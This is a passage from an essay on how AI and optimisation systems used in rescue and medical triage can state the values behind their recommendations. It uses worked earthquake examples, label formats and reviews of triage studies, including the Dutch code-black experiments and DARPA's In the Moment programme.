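Any of the forecasts has a switching point. A would tie with B at 2.4 expected lives if it had eight people with a 30% chance each, so B wins if A has only seven. B also wins if its own survival chance is above 75%. Site C can't win on expected lives at any survival chance, because even if both people there were certain to survive, the total would be two, which is less than B's 2.4.

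Which of these to show depends on what the coordinator can find out. Someone at site A can radio her that he hears only five voices, but he can't tell her that the chance of survival has dropped from 30% to 23%. A headcount is therefore the better switching point to show her, although both come from the same arithmetic.

The other kind of switching point concerns the value itself. Suppose the system scores each site by lives plus a weight *w* times life-years. Then A scores 3.0 + 36*w* and B scores 2.4 + 144*w*, so B is ahead when

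$$108w > 0.6, \quad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{1}{180}$$

A saves 0.6 more lives than B, and B saves 108 more years of life than A, so choosing A means giving up 180 years of life for each additional survivor. B is therefore best if a life-year counts for more than 1/180 of a life (*w* > 1/180). C is never best, because B saves more lives and more years of life. Most people have no opinion about whether *w* should exceed 1/180, but they may well have one about whether to give up 180 years of life for one more survivor.

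As with the intensive care bed, someone who goes to B because of a new headcount is correcting the system, but someone who goes there because of the 180 years is overruling whoever set the weight.

The coordinator may also refuse to trade lives against life-years. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that an additive score assumes that its parts are commensurable and that a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. They write that analysts know this and shouldn't use such a score if the client doesn't accept the assumption. A rescue service might hold that lives always come first and that life-years only break ties. Under that rule the team would never go to B, whatever weight life-years were given, and the value statement should make the order plain. But a lead of 0.01 expected lives would then outweigh any number of life-years.

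DeWees and his co-authors want military commanders to set exchange rates like this one in numbers. Machines would list the options, work out the possible results and estimate the probabilities, with occasional help from people, but only people would decide what the results are worth. They imagine a commander who gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier without loss and sinking two carriers but losing two jets, because both come to 1,000 points. If she strongly prefers one outcome, she has set the points wrongly.

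She can also check the values by finding the switching point, where the attack's score changes from negative to positive. Suppose one jet attacks one carrier, with a chance *p* of sinking it and a chance *q* of being lost. The attack scores above zero when 1,000*p* > 500*q*, so under these values she would accept a 40% risk of losing the jet for any chance of success above 20%. She may find that reckless, and it would be hard to see from the two point values alone. The values are also the same for the tenth jet as for the first, which a commander with only two jets left would surely dispute. They also leave out harm to the pilot and to bystanders, though DeWees and his co-authors count both among the harms of an attack.

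They also expect commanders to record such trade-offs in words. Their example is a commander who acknowledges a 12% chance that a subordinate will die and judges the target worth that risk. This comes close to a value statement, and it is better than many labels because one sentence gives the forecast, the harm and the person who made the judgement. They argue that such a record could let subordinates act on the commander's values when they can't reach her. The article is a proposal by three Air Force officers, who report no trial of it.

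### What belongs in the statement

For the earthquake, a full value statement might read:

> I recommend site A. The aim is to save the most lives, and the expected number saved is 3.0 at A, 2.4 at B and 1.8 at C. I haven't counted the years each survivor has left; doing so would favour B. The team is not allowed to enter a site with a gas leak, and nobody has reported a leak. If fewer than eight people are alive at A, I recommend B instead.

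The value statement names the site and the aim separately because people can agree with one but not the other. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for everyday advice from chatbots.

The sentence about what the choice leaves out is harder to write, because any value leaves out nearly everything. The statement can't list the survivors' jobs, their families, and whether they caused their own predicament. A workable test is to include an omitted factor only if counting it would change this recommendation. Counting remaining years of life would change it, so they belong in the statement. If everyone at all three sites had 12 years left, A would also win on life-years (36, against 28.8 at B and 21.6 at C), and the sentence could be left out.

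To apply that test, a system has to run the same forecasts under several values. Planners have done this for whole populations. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared the UK's existing way of allocating donor livers with allocation by need, by utility and by the net benefit of a transplant. In the simulation, allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most life-years across the population. Since March 2018 the UK has offered livers from donors who died of brain death to patients on a national list ranked by benefit. The planners used the comparison to choose a policy, but a rescue system already has the forecasts, so it could repeat the comparison for each decision.

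Hard limits need their own sentence because, unlike weights, they rule out an option however well it scores. If someone reports a gas leak at A, the system will recommend B, and its label "saves the most lives" can still be true. Unless the statement mentions the leak, a coordinator who knows that ten people are trapped at A will think that either the label or the software is wrong.

*Explainable Optimization* (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from disaster relief. Planners may hold back part of their supplies in case of a second shock, such as an outbreak of disease. Survivors without food or shelter see full warehouses and conclude that the authorities have abandoned them. An explanation would have to include when and under what conditions the planners will release the reserve.

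The most important limit in the earthquake is that there is only one team, which is so obvious that a designer might forget it. A second team could go to B and save another 2.4 lives. Analysts call the gain from relaxing a limit a *shadow price*, and Aydın and her co-authors remark that shadow prices mean little to a nurse who questions her shift. People can understand "A second team would save 2.4 more lives" without training in analysis, and it might be the most useful line on the screen if another service has a team to lend.

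### Explanations of optimisation systems

An *optimisation* system is software that searches for the option with the highest score. Researchers in operations research, the field that builds these systems, have mostly proposed ways to explain the limits rather than the values in the score.

*We trust AI with life and death decisions*, a University of Surrey press release, describes a study by Wolfgang Garn and Mehrdad Amirghasemi in the *Annals of Operations Research*. The study uses the *knapsack problem*, in which items have different weights and values and the task is to choose the most valuable load that fits in a bag of limited capacity. The researchers train a machine-learning model to learn what good solutions look like, then apply explanation methods to show in plain language which limits mattered most and which trade-offs excluded items. For a delivery drone, the explanation might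 be that the system put battery limits ahead of the value of the deliveries.

According to the release's headline, people still don't challenge AI's choices. The release describes a study that demonstrates a method on a textbook problem, and it mentions no experiment on how people respond to AI's choices. The method could still help someone who wants to challenge one.

An explanation of a knapsack solution may not help much with a value statement, because the values are inputs to the problem. If a rescue helicopter were carrying injured people instead of a drone carrying parcels, the coordinator could learn that one patient stayed behind because his stretcher takes up two places. She could not learn why the system gave every patient the same value, or gave the young ones more. That gap hardly matters for parcels, since the customer's payment can settle their value, but for patients the choice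 of values is the main moral question.

An analyst can explain an optimiser by fitting one simple model to its scores and another to its choices, but the two may contradict each other. A coordinator might read that A's large headcount explains a score of 3.0, next to an explanation that implies the team should go to B. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025) proposes CLEMO, which explains the score and the choices together. Its knapsack test compares CLEMO with separately fitted regressions and decision trees on 40 problems of 25 items each, and measures both accuracy and incoherence. Coherence is worth having, but a coherent explanation can still be wrong about the system, so later checks need to test for that.

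Aydın and her co-authors go further than the other two, because they ask what an explanation is for. They argue that people in different roles need different things from an explanation, whereas operations researchers have assumed that anyone who can inspect a model's objectives and limits will understand its output. In the earthquake, the designer wants to know whether the weights do what she intended, and the coordinator wants to know whether the plan will still work if a road is blocked. An inspector will ask for proof that the system respected its limits, and the families at B and C will ask whether the choice was fair.

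For people in the families' position, Aydın and her co-authors call for "teleological" explanations, which give the purpose behind a decision as well as its cause. If a hospital postpones an operation because a trauma case needs the only anaesthetist, the patient should hear that the staff followed a clinical priority rule and didn't forget him. That explanation is a value statement for the person who loses out. The article calls for research and doesn't test whether such explanations work. They also warn that some true explanations backfire, such as telling a rejected job applicant that she would have got the job had she been younger. The families at C couldn't have changed the fact that only two people were at their site, but they are still owed the reason.

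### A label, a rival or a table

The sample statement above is about seventy words long, which may be too long for someone with half a minute. Designers can shorten it or replace it with a table, and the format affects which ethical question the coordinator can answer.

| Format | What the coordinator sees | What she can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "Site A. Maximises expected lives saved." | Whether saving the most lives is an acceptable aim |
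| Label with a rival option | "Site A saves the most lives. Site B would save 0.6 fewer lives but 108 more life-years." | Whether that aim is worth what it costs today |
| Full table | Every site scored under every value | Whether any other value points elsewhere, and by how much |

With only the label, she can check whether the system follows the policy she learned in training, but she could have done that months before the earthquake. The label is the same whether A is best by every measure or choosing A gives up 108 years of life.

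The rival option makes the conflict visible, and the best evidence for including it comes from a study of robots. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes an imaginary delivery robot that has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion on people in private areas. For each aim, the software looks for another route that does better on that aim without being an inferior choice overall. It then fills in a fixed sentence with what the other route would gain and lose, and the judgement that the gain isn't worth the loss. If the robot's route is already the best on some aim, the software reports that.

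In the experiment, 99 online participants each received a set of priorities expressed as prices, such as a dollar for every second of travel. In three cases, they judged whether the robot's route was the best available for those priorities. Everyone saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw one to three rival routes with the explanations.

The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with the rival routes (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Sukkerd and her colleagues' coefficients imply that, for a typical participant, the probability of a correct answer rose from about 68% to 89% when the route matched the priorities, and from about 44% to 75% when it didn't. Without a rival route, then, people did slightly worse than a coin toss at noticing that the robot had the wrong priorities, and they were about as confident in those cases as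 in the others.

This is good support for adding the rival option, but the participants applied prices that someone had given them, which is easier than consulting one's own conscience. They could also use a calculator and had no deadline.

The choice of rival also matters, because the coordinator will think about the survivors' ages if the screen compares A with B, and about certainty if it compares A with C. A designer who always picks a weak rival can make any recommendation look good. Sukkerd and her colleagues reduce this risk by looking for a rival for every aim and requiring it to differ enough from the chosen plan to be informative. In the earthquake, that means showing both B and C. Too many rivals would obscure the point, though. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes minimal explanations, which avoid this by giving only the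 critical reasons for and against a decision. By that standard, the screen should keep B but could drop C, because C improves the chance of at least one survivor by less than two percentage points.

With a full table, the coordinator doesn't depend on the designer's choice of rival, at least among the values that have a column. She can see that B is far ahead on life-years and that the three sites are nearly level on the chance of a survivor. But if the table has no label, she can't tell which column produced the recommendation, and she can easily choose a site first and then look for a column that supports it.

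The layout of the value statement can make it easier or harder to understand. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 people pairs of equally good ways to pack items into bins and asked which was easier to understand. People preferred sorted displays, packings close to what a simple step-by-step rule would produce, and bins with simple contents. In the earthquake example, this suggests sorting the rows by the guiding value, so that the recommended site comes first. But participants only reported which packing seemed easier, and the researchers did not test whether they understood it better or could understand it quickly.

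The label with one rival and one switching point seems the best compromise for most urgent decisions. The table is better for training and later reviews, when people have time to read it.

### True labels that mislead

A statement in any of these formats can be true and still mislead. For instance, "lives saved" doesn't specify when survivors are counted. Suppose many of the people rescued at A later die of crush injuries, so that only 70% are alive after a month, compared with 95% at B. A still saves more lives on the day (3.0 against 2.4), but B saves more after a month (2.28 against 2.10). A system that recommends A and one that recommends B could both carry the label "maximises expected lives saved".

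The UK's liver allocation shows how much a time horizon can matter. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes that the UK's Transplant Benefit Score draws on 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor. NHSBT, the body that runs organ donation in the UK, defines the score as estimated five-year survival with a particular donor's liver minus estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. A young patient who could live for another forty years gets no credit for the last thirty-five. After the score came in, donor livers shifted from younger to older patients. People describe the score as a measure of the life-years that a transplant adds, but few would expect this shift from the words "maximises life-years".

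The same thing happens with the three sites. If the system stops counting at five years, the expected life-years are 15 at A, 12 at B and 9 at C, so A ranks first. Every survivor in the example lives longer than five years, so the capped measure is just lives multiplied by five. B ranks first only if the horizon is longer than 15 years. An accurate label would be "Maximises life-years over the next five years", which is only five words longer than "Maximises life-years".

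The phrase "lives saved" also omits whose lives are counted. The score for site A covers the ten people trapped there but not the rescuers. Suppose the team has five members, each with a 15% risk of dying at A and a 2% risk at B. Subtracting their expected deaths leaves 2.25 lives saved at A and 2.30 at B, so the recommendation changes from A to B. A coordinator who reads "lives saved" may well assume that the system has already counted her team.

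The word "expected" leaves out the most. If the ten people at A live or die independently, between one and five of them will survive in about 92% of cases. Suppose instead that they are all behind one wall, with a 70% chance that it falls and kills everyone and a 30% chance that all ten survive. The expected number of survivors is 3.0 in both cases. If the people at B and C also share a single fate, the chance of bringing at least one person out is 30% at A, 60% at B and 90% at C. The coordinator who wanted to avoid coming back with nobody then has a strong reason to prefer C. She had little reason to prefer it when survival was independent, but the label is the same in both cases.

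Doubt about the forecast itself is a different problem. The 30% at A may be the middle of a range from 20% to 40%. A system that maximises expected lives still chooses A, because it uses only the average. But the switching point of 24% is within that range, so a second look at A could change the decision. Whether to take that look depends on how many people would die during the delay.

Labels for mixed scores can also mislead when the values overlap. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) warns that when values depend on each other, an explanation may credit a decision to the wrong one. Lives and life-years overlap because every survivor adds to both. With a weight of 1/100, A scores 3.36 and B scores 3.84. Lives account for nearly nine-tenths of A's score and more than six-tenths of B's, so a designer might describe the system as mainly concerned with saving lives.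 But the team would go to A if only lives counted, and it goes to B because the score includes life-years.

Even "equal chances" could mean two things here. If the coordinator draws lots so that each site has a one-in-three chance of a visit, a person at A has a 10% chance of surviving and a person at C has a 30% chance. To give everyone the same chance of survival, about 16%, she would have to weight the draw 6 to 3 to 2 for A, B and C. Someone has to decide which meaning applies before the team is standing by.

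## Setting the value before the emergency

A coordinator who has half a minute to send out a rescue team can't also work out what she means by "equal chances". She and her colleagues could settle that months earlier, when they have time to argue about it, and software could apply their answer when the call comes in.

The method has four steps. It starts with *value elicitation*, which means asking people about their values in a form developers can build into a system. The developers then encode the answers as a rule or a target. The system applies it during the emergency, and afterwards people review what the system did and change what they don't like. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a common notation for describing who handles each part of a moral decision and when, using surgical robots and drone surveillance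 as examples.

A value that people have chosen and written down in advance is easy to display, so the method suits value statements well. But people's questionnaire answers may not match what they would want with a patient in front of them. Developers also have to make further choices when they turn the answers into numbers.

### What a quarter of a point can do

The simple scoring rule in van der Waa and colleagues' simulated hospital shows how much those further choices matter. A patient starts with 3 points for severe symptoms or 2 for average ones, and each preference the human partner has stated on four social traits adds or subtracts 0.25. A patient needs 2.5 points for intensive care.

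Suppose a doctor favours patients under 60 and medical workers, and gives no priority on the other two traits. A 35-year-old nurse with average symptoms fits both preferences, so she scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and gets intensive care. A 70-year-old retired teacher with severe symptoms fits neither and scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the two tie although he is much sicker. If the doctor also favours patients with children, and the teacher has none, his score falls to 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and he goes to the ward.

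| Preferences the doctor states | Who moves up a level of care | Who moves down a level |
|---|---|---|
| One | Nobody | Nobody |
| Two | Patients who fit both | Nobody |
| Three | Patients who fit all three | Patients who fit none |
| Four | Patients who fit at least three | Patients who fit none |

A doctor filling in the questionnaire cannot predict this pattern, because she gives only the direction of each preference, while the researchers chose the quarter of a point and the cut-offs. She may have meant age to decide only between two equally sick patients, but the rule gives it much more weight than that. To make the traits pure tie-breakers, the researchers would have had to set each one below 0.125 points, so that all four together stayed below the half-point that lifts a patient to the next level.

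She would probably notice the problem if she saw some results before her shift. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that when people's control over an agent takes effect only later, the agent could explain the consequences, for instance by simulating its own behaviour. For a rule like this one, it might be enough to list sixteen sample patients and the care each would get.

### Seven professionals and three divisions of work

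Van der Waa and colleagues tested their agents in November 2020 with seven health professionals in the Netherlands. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each triaged 16 patients alone, then did three more rounds of 16 with an agent, thinking aloud throughout and answering questions afterwards. One participant missed the round with divided work because of a technical fault.

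| Division of work | What the agent did | Where its values came from |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommended care for each patient, while the professional made every decision | The choices of ten non-experts |
| Divided work | Triaged routine patients and passed moral conflicts to the professional, who could change the allocation | The professional's own questionnaire |
| Autonomous agent | Triaged every patient while the professional watched | The professional's own questionnaire |

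In the round with divided work, the agent treated a case as a moral conflict if two patients had the same score and only one bed was left. An agent with this job needs a simpler model of human values than an autonomous one, because it only has to recognise the conflict and leave a person to settle it.

The professionals liked advice best, though the paper variously reports that three, five or all seven did. Six ranked the autonomous agent last, and the seventh would accept it only if a human could overrule it. When the agent gave advice, they felt responsible for the patients and adequately in control. When they divided the work with the agent, most found it hard to keep an overview, because any patient the agent sent to intensive care took a bed they might have wanted for someone else. Two felt no such pressure. They had noticed that the agent followed the values they had stated, and they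 let it do its share.

The autonomous agent made all seven participants uncomfortable. Two said that it followed their questionnaire answers, and three said that they understood its reasoning, though one of those three added that understanding it didn't mean always agreeing with it. None felt that filling in the questionnaire had given them any control.

That is discouraging for anyone who wants to set values in advance, but the study left out the review, which is the step most likely to help. Van der Waa and colleagues describe a design in which people watch what the agent does with their values and then revise those values. In the study, the professionals answered the questionnaire only once, and the same answers guided the agent in both later rounds. Everyone also worked with the agents in the same order, with the autonomous one last, so tiredness may have contributed to their dislike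 of it. The study had seven participants, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

The professionals wrongly assumed that the agent represented what doctors in general would do, when it represented the ten non-experts. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best". They took advice that matched their first opinion as confirmation, and many took advice that differed as a sign to change their decision. Van der Waa and colleagues see possible automation bias in this behaviour. A line on the screen naming the source might have made the professionals more sceptical, but the researchers didn't try one.

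The agents gave written explanations, but the professionals mostly ignored them, blaming time pressure. One complained that the text took too long to read and asked for pictures instead. Another skipped the explanations because he believed the agent represented other doctors. One said of the autonomous agent, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". In interviews afterwards, all the professionals called explanations useful.

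When people did ask for an explanation, it was most often because the agent had decided differently from them. None of these explanations was a value statement, but if people read the reasons only when they already disagree, a value statement that they have to open will not help someone who has accepted a bad recommendation too easily.

### Twenty-one lay participants under "code black"

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Dutch government prepared a protocol for "code black", the stage at which hospitals could no longer give every new patient normal care. It set out how to choose between patients on non-medical grounds. For example, a health worker who had caught the virus on duty would come before an otherwise similar patient. The crisis eased, and hospitals never had to apply the protocol.

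Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) simplified these Dutch guidelines for a larger experiment, which they ran in February 2021 while the public was still arguing about code black. Twenty-one people without medical training played the doctor. In each round they had 16 patients, three intensive care beds and six ward beds, with more severe cases than intensive care could take. After a round alone, they worked with the same three kinds of agent as the professionals had, this time in random order.

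To check whether the decisions also complied with the guidelines, the researchers asked an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience to mark beforehand which decisions would comply for each of the 64 patients. By his standard, participants complied in 54% of decisions. They complied most often when they divided the work with the agent, next most often when it advised them, and least often when they worked alone. The autonomous agent did not do significantly better than participants working alone. More of the simulated patients also survived when the agent advised participants or divided the work with them.

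The division of work did not significantly affect how much control people felt they had or how satisfied they were with the decisions afterwards. Participants generally reported feeling in control, although they found the task difficult and broke the guidelines in almost half of their decisions. Some told the experiment leader they worried about whether they had done the right thing. Feeling in control is therefore weak evidence of having it, which is also a reason to be cautious about the professionals' answers in the earlier study. Participants reported less moral strain when the agent decided alone, but they liked that round least.

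### Values that left no trace

Before working with an agent, participants said whether age, gender, family situation and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and in which direction. Van den Bosch and colleagues then scored each decision +1 if it matched the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated. The average scores were close to zero in every round, so participants' stated values did not predict their decisions.

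The autonomous agent's results cast doubt on the reading that people abandon their stated values under pressure. The researchers had programmed the agent with each participant's answers, yet it scored −0.14, slightly worse than the participants did alone (−0.02). Because the agent had the values built in, the measure is probably at fault for not detecting them. In the paper's example, a participant favours married patients, and any decision to send one home counts against that value, even if the patient had mild symptoms and nobody would have given him a bed.

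Participants also had few chances to act on their own values, because they were told to follow the guidelines wherever these gave an answer. Van den Bosch and colleagues themselves blame the questions. Someone can answer yes or no to whether gender should matter without thinking about a particular man and woman who both need the last bed. The researchers recommend a dialogue, or vivid cases that bring out the emotions attached to a value.

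The encoding caused trouble here too. The formula differed from the one in the earlier study. It gave each patient between −1 and +1 on five characteristics (fitness and the four social traits), added them up, divided by five and added the result to the severity score:

$$\text{score} = \text{severity} + \tfrac{1}{5}\left(\text{fitness} + \text{age} + \text{profession} + \text{gender} + \text{marital status}\right)$$

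Intensive care now required a score of 3 and a ward bed a score of 2. Severe cases started at 3, so any negative total sent the patient to the ward. Being 70 was enough, because that age scored −0.5 on the guidelines' scale and the patient's score became 2.9.

A participant couldn't prevent this by answering that age should play no part, because the agent then applied the guidelines' own age scale. That can be defended, since a hospital's guidelines bind everyone who works there. But for that participant, the value statement "this agent follows the values you gave us" would have been wrong about age.

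The same patient can also receive different care under the two formulas. Van den Bosch and colleagues work through the case of a 62-year-old married nurse with moderate symptoms and low fitness. The participant favours older patients, women, married people and health workers, so the nurse fits every preference. She scores 2.6 and goes to the ward. Under the rule from 2021, she would score 2 + 1 = 3 and go to intensive care if she has children. The participant's moral views are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from arithmetic that a programmer chose.

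### A purpose behind the rules

Participants learned in their briefing that the purpose of triage was to save as many lives as possible, and that under code black their decisions should do good for as many people as possible. According to Van den Bosch and colleagues, many participants found that applying the guidelines strictly to each patient caused shortages later, so they relaxed the guidelines for individual patients. Under the guidelines, someone with severe symptoms who was otherwise fit should have gone to intensive care, but a participant might send him to the ward to keep the bed for a sicker patient.

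An invented example shows when this makes sense. Suppose the fit patient has a 70% chance of survival on the ward and 85% in intensive care, so the bed adds 0.15 expected lives. A sicker patient who arrives later would gain 0.50 from it. If the bed stays empty when no such patient comes, then keeping it free is better as long as the chance *q* of a later arrival satisfies

$$0.50\,q > 0.15, \quad \text{that is, } q > 0.30$$

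A participant who knew only the guidelines would have had no reason to weigh the two patients against each other, but one who also knew the purpose could see that following a rule to the letter might defeat that purpose. This suggests that stating a purpose can help people with cases that a rule handles badly, which is much the same reason for telling a doctor what a ranking is meant to achieve.

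The evidence for this is weak, however. Van den Bosch and colleagues admit that their design cannot show whether participants broke the guidelines on purpose, or whether any deliberate breaches helped. Some participants may have made mistakes because they were new to triage. The ambulance nurse had also judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free, so a decision to hold back a bed counted as a breach even if it was wise. The 54% figure therefore probably understates how well people served the guidelines' purpose.

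The experiment also doesn't test a value statement from an AI. The purpose came from the researchers' briefing, which everyone heard before every round, so there was no group without it to compare against. The advising agent showed statistics and a recommendation but didn't state an aim of its own. A proper test would give two groups the same agent and the same patients, and show only one group what the agent was trying to achieve.

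### Systems with adjustable values

A hospital could avoid writing a new formula for every user if the same system could take on different values on request. The largest effort to build such systems for triage is In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, its manager Matt Turek explained that the usual ways of evaluating AI need an agreed right answer, which difficult decisions often don't have. The programme therefore measures how closely an algorithm matches people whom others trust to decide. Turek (2024) describes a numerical score for this alignment and defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the system.

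DARPA (2023) divided the work among several organisations. Some would identify and measure the traits that distinguish one human decision-maker from another. The software company Kitware and the research institute Parallax would build algorithms that could match those traits, and the contractor CACI would test whether people trusted the algorithms. Others would advise on ethics, law and policy.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provided an early test set of short triage scenarios. Each scenario has a question and several possible answers, and each answer shows a high or low level of some trait. The traits came from earlier research and interviews with triage experts.

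Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, used this test set to compare language models. They list six traits: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. They describe the desired trait in the instructions the model reads before each scenario. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. Without a target trait, the model recommends treating the thief first because his injuries are worse. When the target is high moral desert, it recommends treating the other person first and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

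A model without a target gets about 50% on this test, presumably because it gives the same answer whether the right one is "high" or "low". With instructions, the four models that Ravichandran and colleagues tested averaged between 65.7% and 75.3%. The larger version of Kaleido, a different kind of model that judges whether a choice supports or opposes a given value, reached 82.6%.

Accuracy varied widely between values, which the averages don't show. Kaleido was right every time on protocol focus but only half the time on fairness, which is no better than ignoring the target. On risk aversion, one language model scored 87.5% and another 50%. On utilitarianism, the value closest to saving the most lives, the four language models scored between 64.3% and 73.8%. If a hospital picked "utilitarianism" from a menu, the system would therefore quite often make decisions that didn't match that value,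 and which values it got wrong would depend on the underlying model.

### Matching a person with a distance

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, split the task in two. The language model no longer picks an option. It only scores how strongly each option expresses each trait, on a scale from 0 to 1, and writes a short reason for the score. A separate formula then chooses the option whose scores are closest to the target:

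$$d(x) = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(s_k(x) - t_k\right)^2}$$

Here *s<sub>k</sub>(x)* is the score of option *x* on trait *k*, and *t<sub>k</sub>* is the target for that trait. The system picks the option with the smallest *d*.

In the thief example, with invented scores, treating the thief first scores 0.1 on moral desert and treating the other person first scores 0.9. If the target is 0.6, the thief's distance from it is 0.5 and the other person's is 0.3, so the other person goes first. If we add utilitarianism as a second trait with a target of 0.9, treating the thief first scores 0.9 on it because his injuries are worse, and treating the other person first scores 0.4. The thief's combined distance stays at 0.5 and the other person's rises to about 0.58, so the thief now goes first.

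Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) presents this separation as a way to let people review and challenge a recommendation. The formula makes one part of the process clear. It also makes other values easy to try, because the model scores the options once and the formula can compare them with any target. Adams and colleagues count 117,649 possible targets for six traits with seven levels each. A screen could easily show a medic that a colleague who cared less about moral desert would treat the thief first. Seeing this kind of rival option helped people judge the delivery robot's route.

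But the scores are still a language model's estimates, and a medic who disagrees about how much an option expresses fairness would find the mistake in those scores. Adams and colleagues also tested the method on everyday moral questions from Reddit and on ratings of chatbot answers. They report that it matched targets better than the rival methods, but those results don't show how well it works for triage.

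A system that minimises distance ranks options by how close each trait is to its target, whereas one that maximises expected lives saved always ranks saving more lives higher. If the target for utilitarianism is 0.6, an option that scores 0.6 beats one that scores 0.9, other things being equal. A more accurate value statement for the distance-based system would be "This is the option closest to how you decided in training, where you gave little weight to blame." "This ranking aims to save the most lives" would be false, even with a high target. A medic can check the first statement against her memory of the training, but it gives a patient's family no reason why anyone should decide that way.

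### Do people trust a system that matches them?

CACI's team has tested this with military medical staff. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for 64 people, most of them combat medics. They measured four traits, which differ from those in the earlier test set:

- merit focus, or how far someone takes patients' blame for the situation into account
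- affiliation focus, or how far someone favours patients from their own unit
- personal safety, or how far someone puts their own safety first in danger
- search or stay, or whether someone looks for more casualties or keeps treating those they have

Each participant first made decisions in scenarios that measured these traits. They then saw decisions by several AI systems and rated how much they trusted each one. One system was set to match the participant closely, one was set to be as unlike them as possible, and one had no target.

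People trusted a system more if its decisions resembled their own. The correlation was small, at 0.22 for single traits and 0.23 for several at once, so resemblance accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to delegate either to the matching system or to the one with no target, "delegators" chose the matching system 85% of the time, according to the presentation. That figure may leave out people who didn't want to delegate at all.

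Kitware's pages give 85% as a goal for the programme's second phase, up from 60%, but define it differently. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes it as how often people prefer a matching system to an ordinary one. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as the share of decisions that people hand over to AI. A medic could choose the matching system every time and still prefer to make every decision herself. Park and colleagues match chatbot advisers to people's answers on a general values questionnaire. Their approach is better because they ask separately whether people would consult an adviser, let it draft a message or let it act for them, and they allow people to decline its help altogether.

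The most encouraging result for value elicitation is that the medics' decisions in the scenarios predicted what they did later in virtual reality, where they could move around and treat casualties freely. McVay and colleagues report effects on the order of treatment and on evacuation, among other things, but don't give their size. In the Dutch experiment, answers to direct questions had predicted nothing. The two studies differ in many ways, but the contrast fits Van den Bosch and colleagues' suspicion that watching people choose is better than asking them for their principles.

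### Values that people would stand by

Watching people choose also picks up habits they wouldn't defend. A medic may favour her own unit without having decided to. A system that matches her will do the same, and she will probably trust it more for that. The First Geneva Convention allows medics to treat one wounded soldier before another only for urgent medical reasons, so this system would be unlawful even though it matched her well and she trusted it. The In the Moment results show whether people recognise their own way of deciding, but not whether they or anyone else should decide that way.

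*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. Several interviewees worried that they were biased towards certain patients, for instance towards those with dependants because they were parents themselves. They hoped that an AI could be more objective, so one that faithfully copied their choices would disappoint them. Two others would let an AI apply a strategy that human experts had decided on.

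This is a good reason to make the review a fixed part of the method. After a medic has worked through the scenarios, the system could show her a plain summary: "You treated members of your own unit first in seven of ten cases. Should I do the same?" This would also be a value statement, but she would read it at a desk, where she has time to think about it and may be embarrassed by it. If she says no, the developers learn that she rejects a pattern in her own choices, which neither a questionnaire nor her behaviour would have shown them.

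*Position* (2026) builds a similar idea into a survey about life-or-death decisions. People compare several imaginary AI systems, including one whose reasoning closely mirrors how they would want to decide if they had enough time and information. In one version people can modify that reasoning, and in another they can't. For a scenario about allocating kidneys when staff are short, the survey tells people to assume that all the systems match their considered decisions equally often, so any preference should come from how the systems reason, or from being able to understand and correct them, rather than from accuracy.

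How much a person can correct during the emergency itself is still unsettled. In August 2026, Kitware wrote that a human must always be able to override the system when the stakes are high. But its account of the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, describes the goal as "human-off-the-loop delegation". Under that arrangement, nobody would be there to read a value statement when the system acts. The people who approve the settings beforehand and those who examine the decisions later would need it instead, and they have time to read the full table.

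## Checking that the stated value is the one at work

Before a triage system goes into service, somebody has to check that its value statement is *faithful*, meaning that it names the value that drives the recommendation. Even a faithful statement can mislead, as "lives saved" does when it leaves out the rescuers. An unfaithful one does more harm, because the decider judges a value that the system doesn't follow and may accept a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected.

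### How a value statement can be false

If the system is an explicit optimiser, testers can read its objective function, but that function may rely on a proxy, such as past spending in place of need. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a widely used healthcare algorithm that did this and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. A label such as "puts the sickest first" would have described the designers' intention but not how the algorithm actually ranked patients.

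A constraint can also shape a recommendation more than the stated value does. Suppose a hospital's system maximises expected lives saved but may not give a bed to anyone likely to need it for more than ten days. Older patients tend to recover more slowly, so the limit excludes many of them before the system scores anyone. The formula matches the stated value, but the limit decides many of the hardest cases.

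When a model learns from past decisions, nobody has written down the value it follows. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a language model to reproduce the urgency scores in the records of an emergency department in Bordeaux. A developer who labelled such a model "treats the most urgent first" would be describing the staff's instructions and assuming that the staff always followed them.

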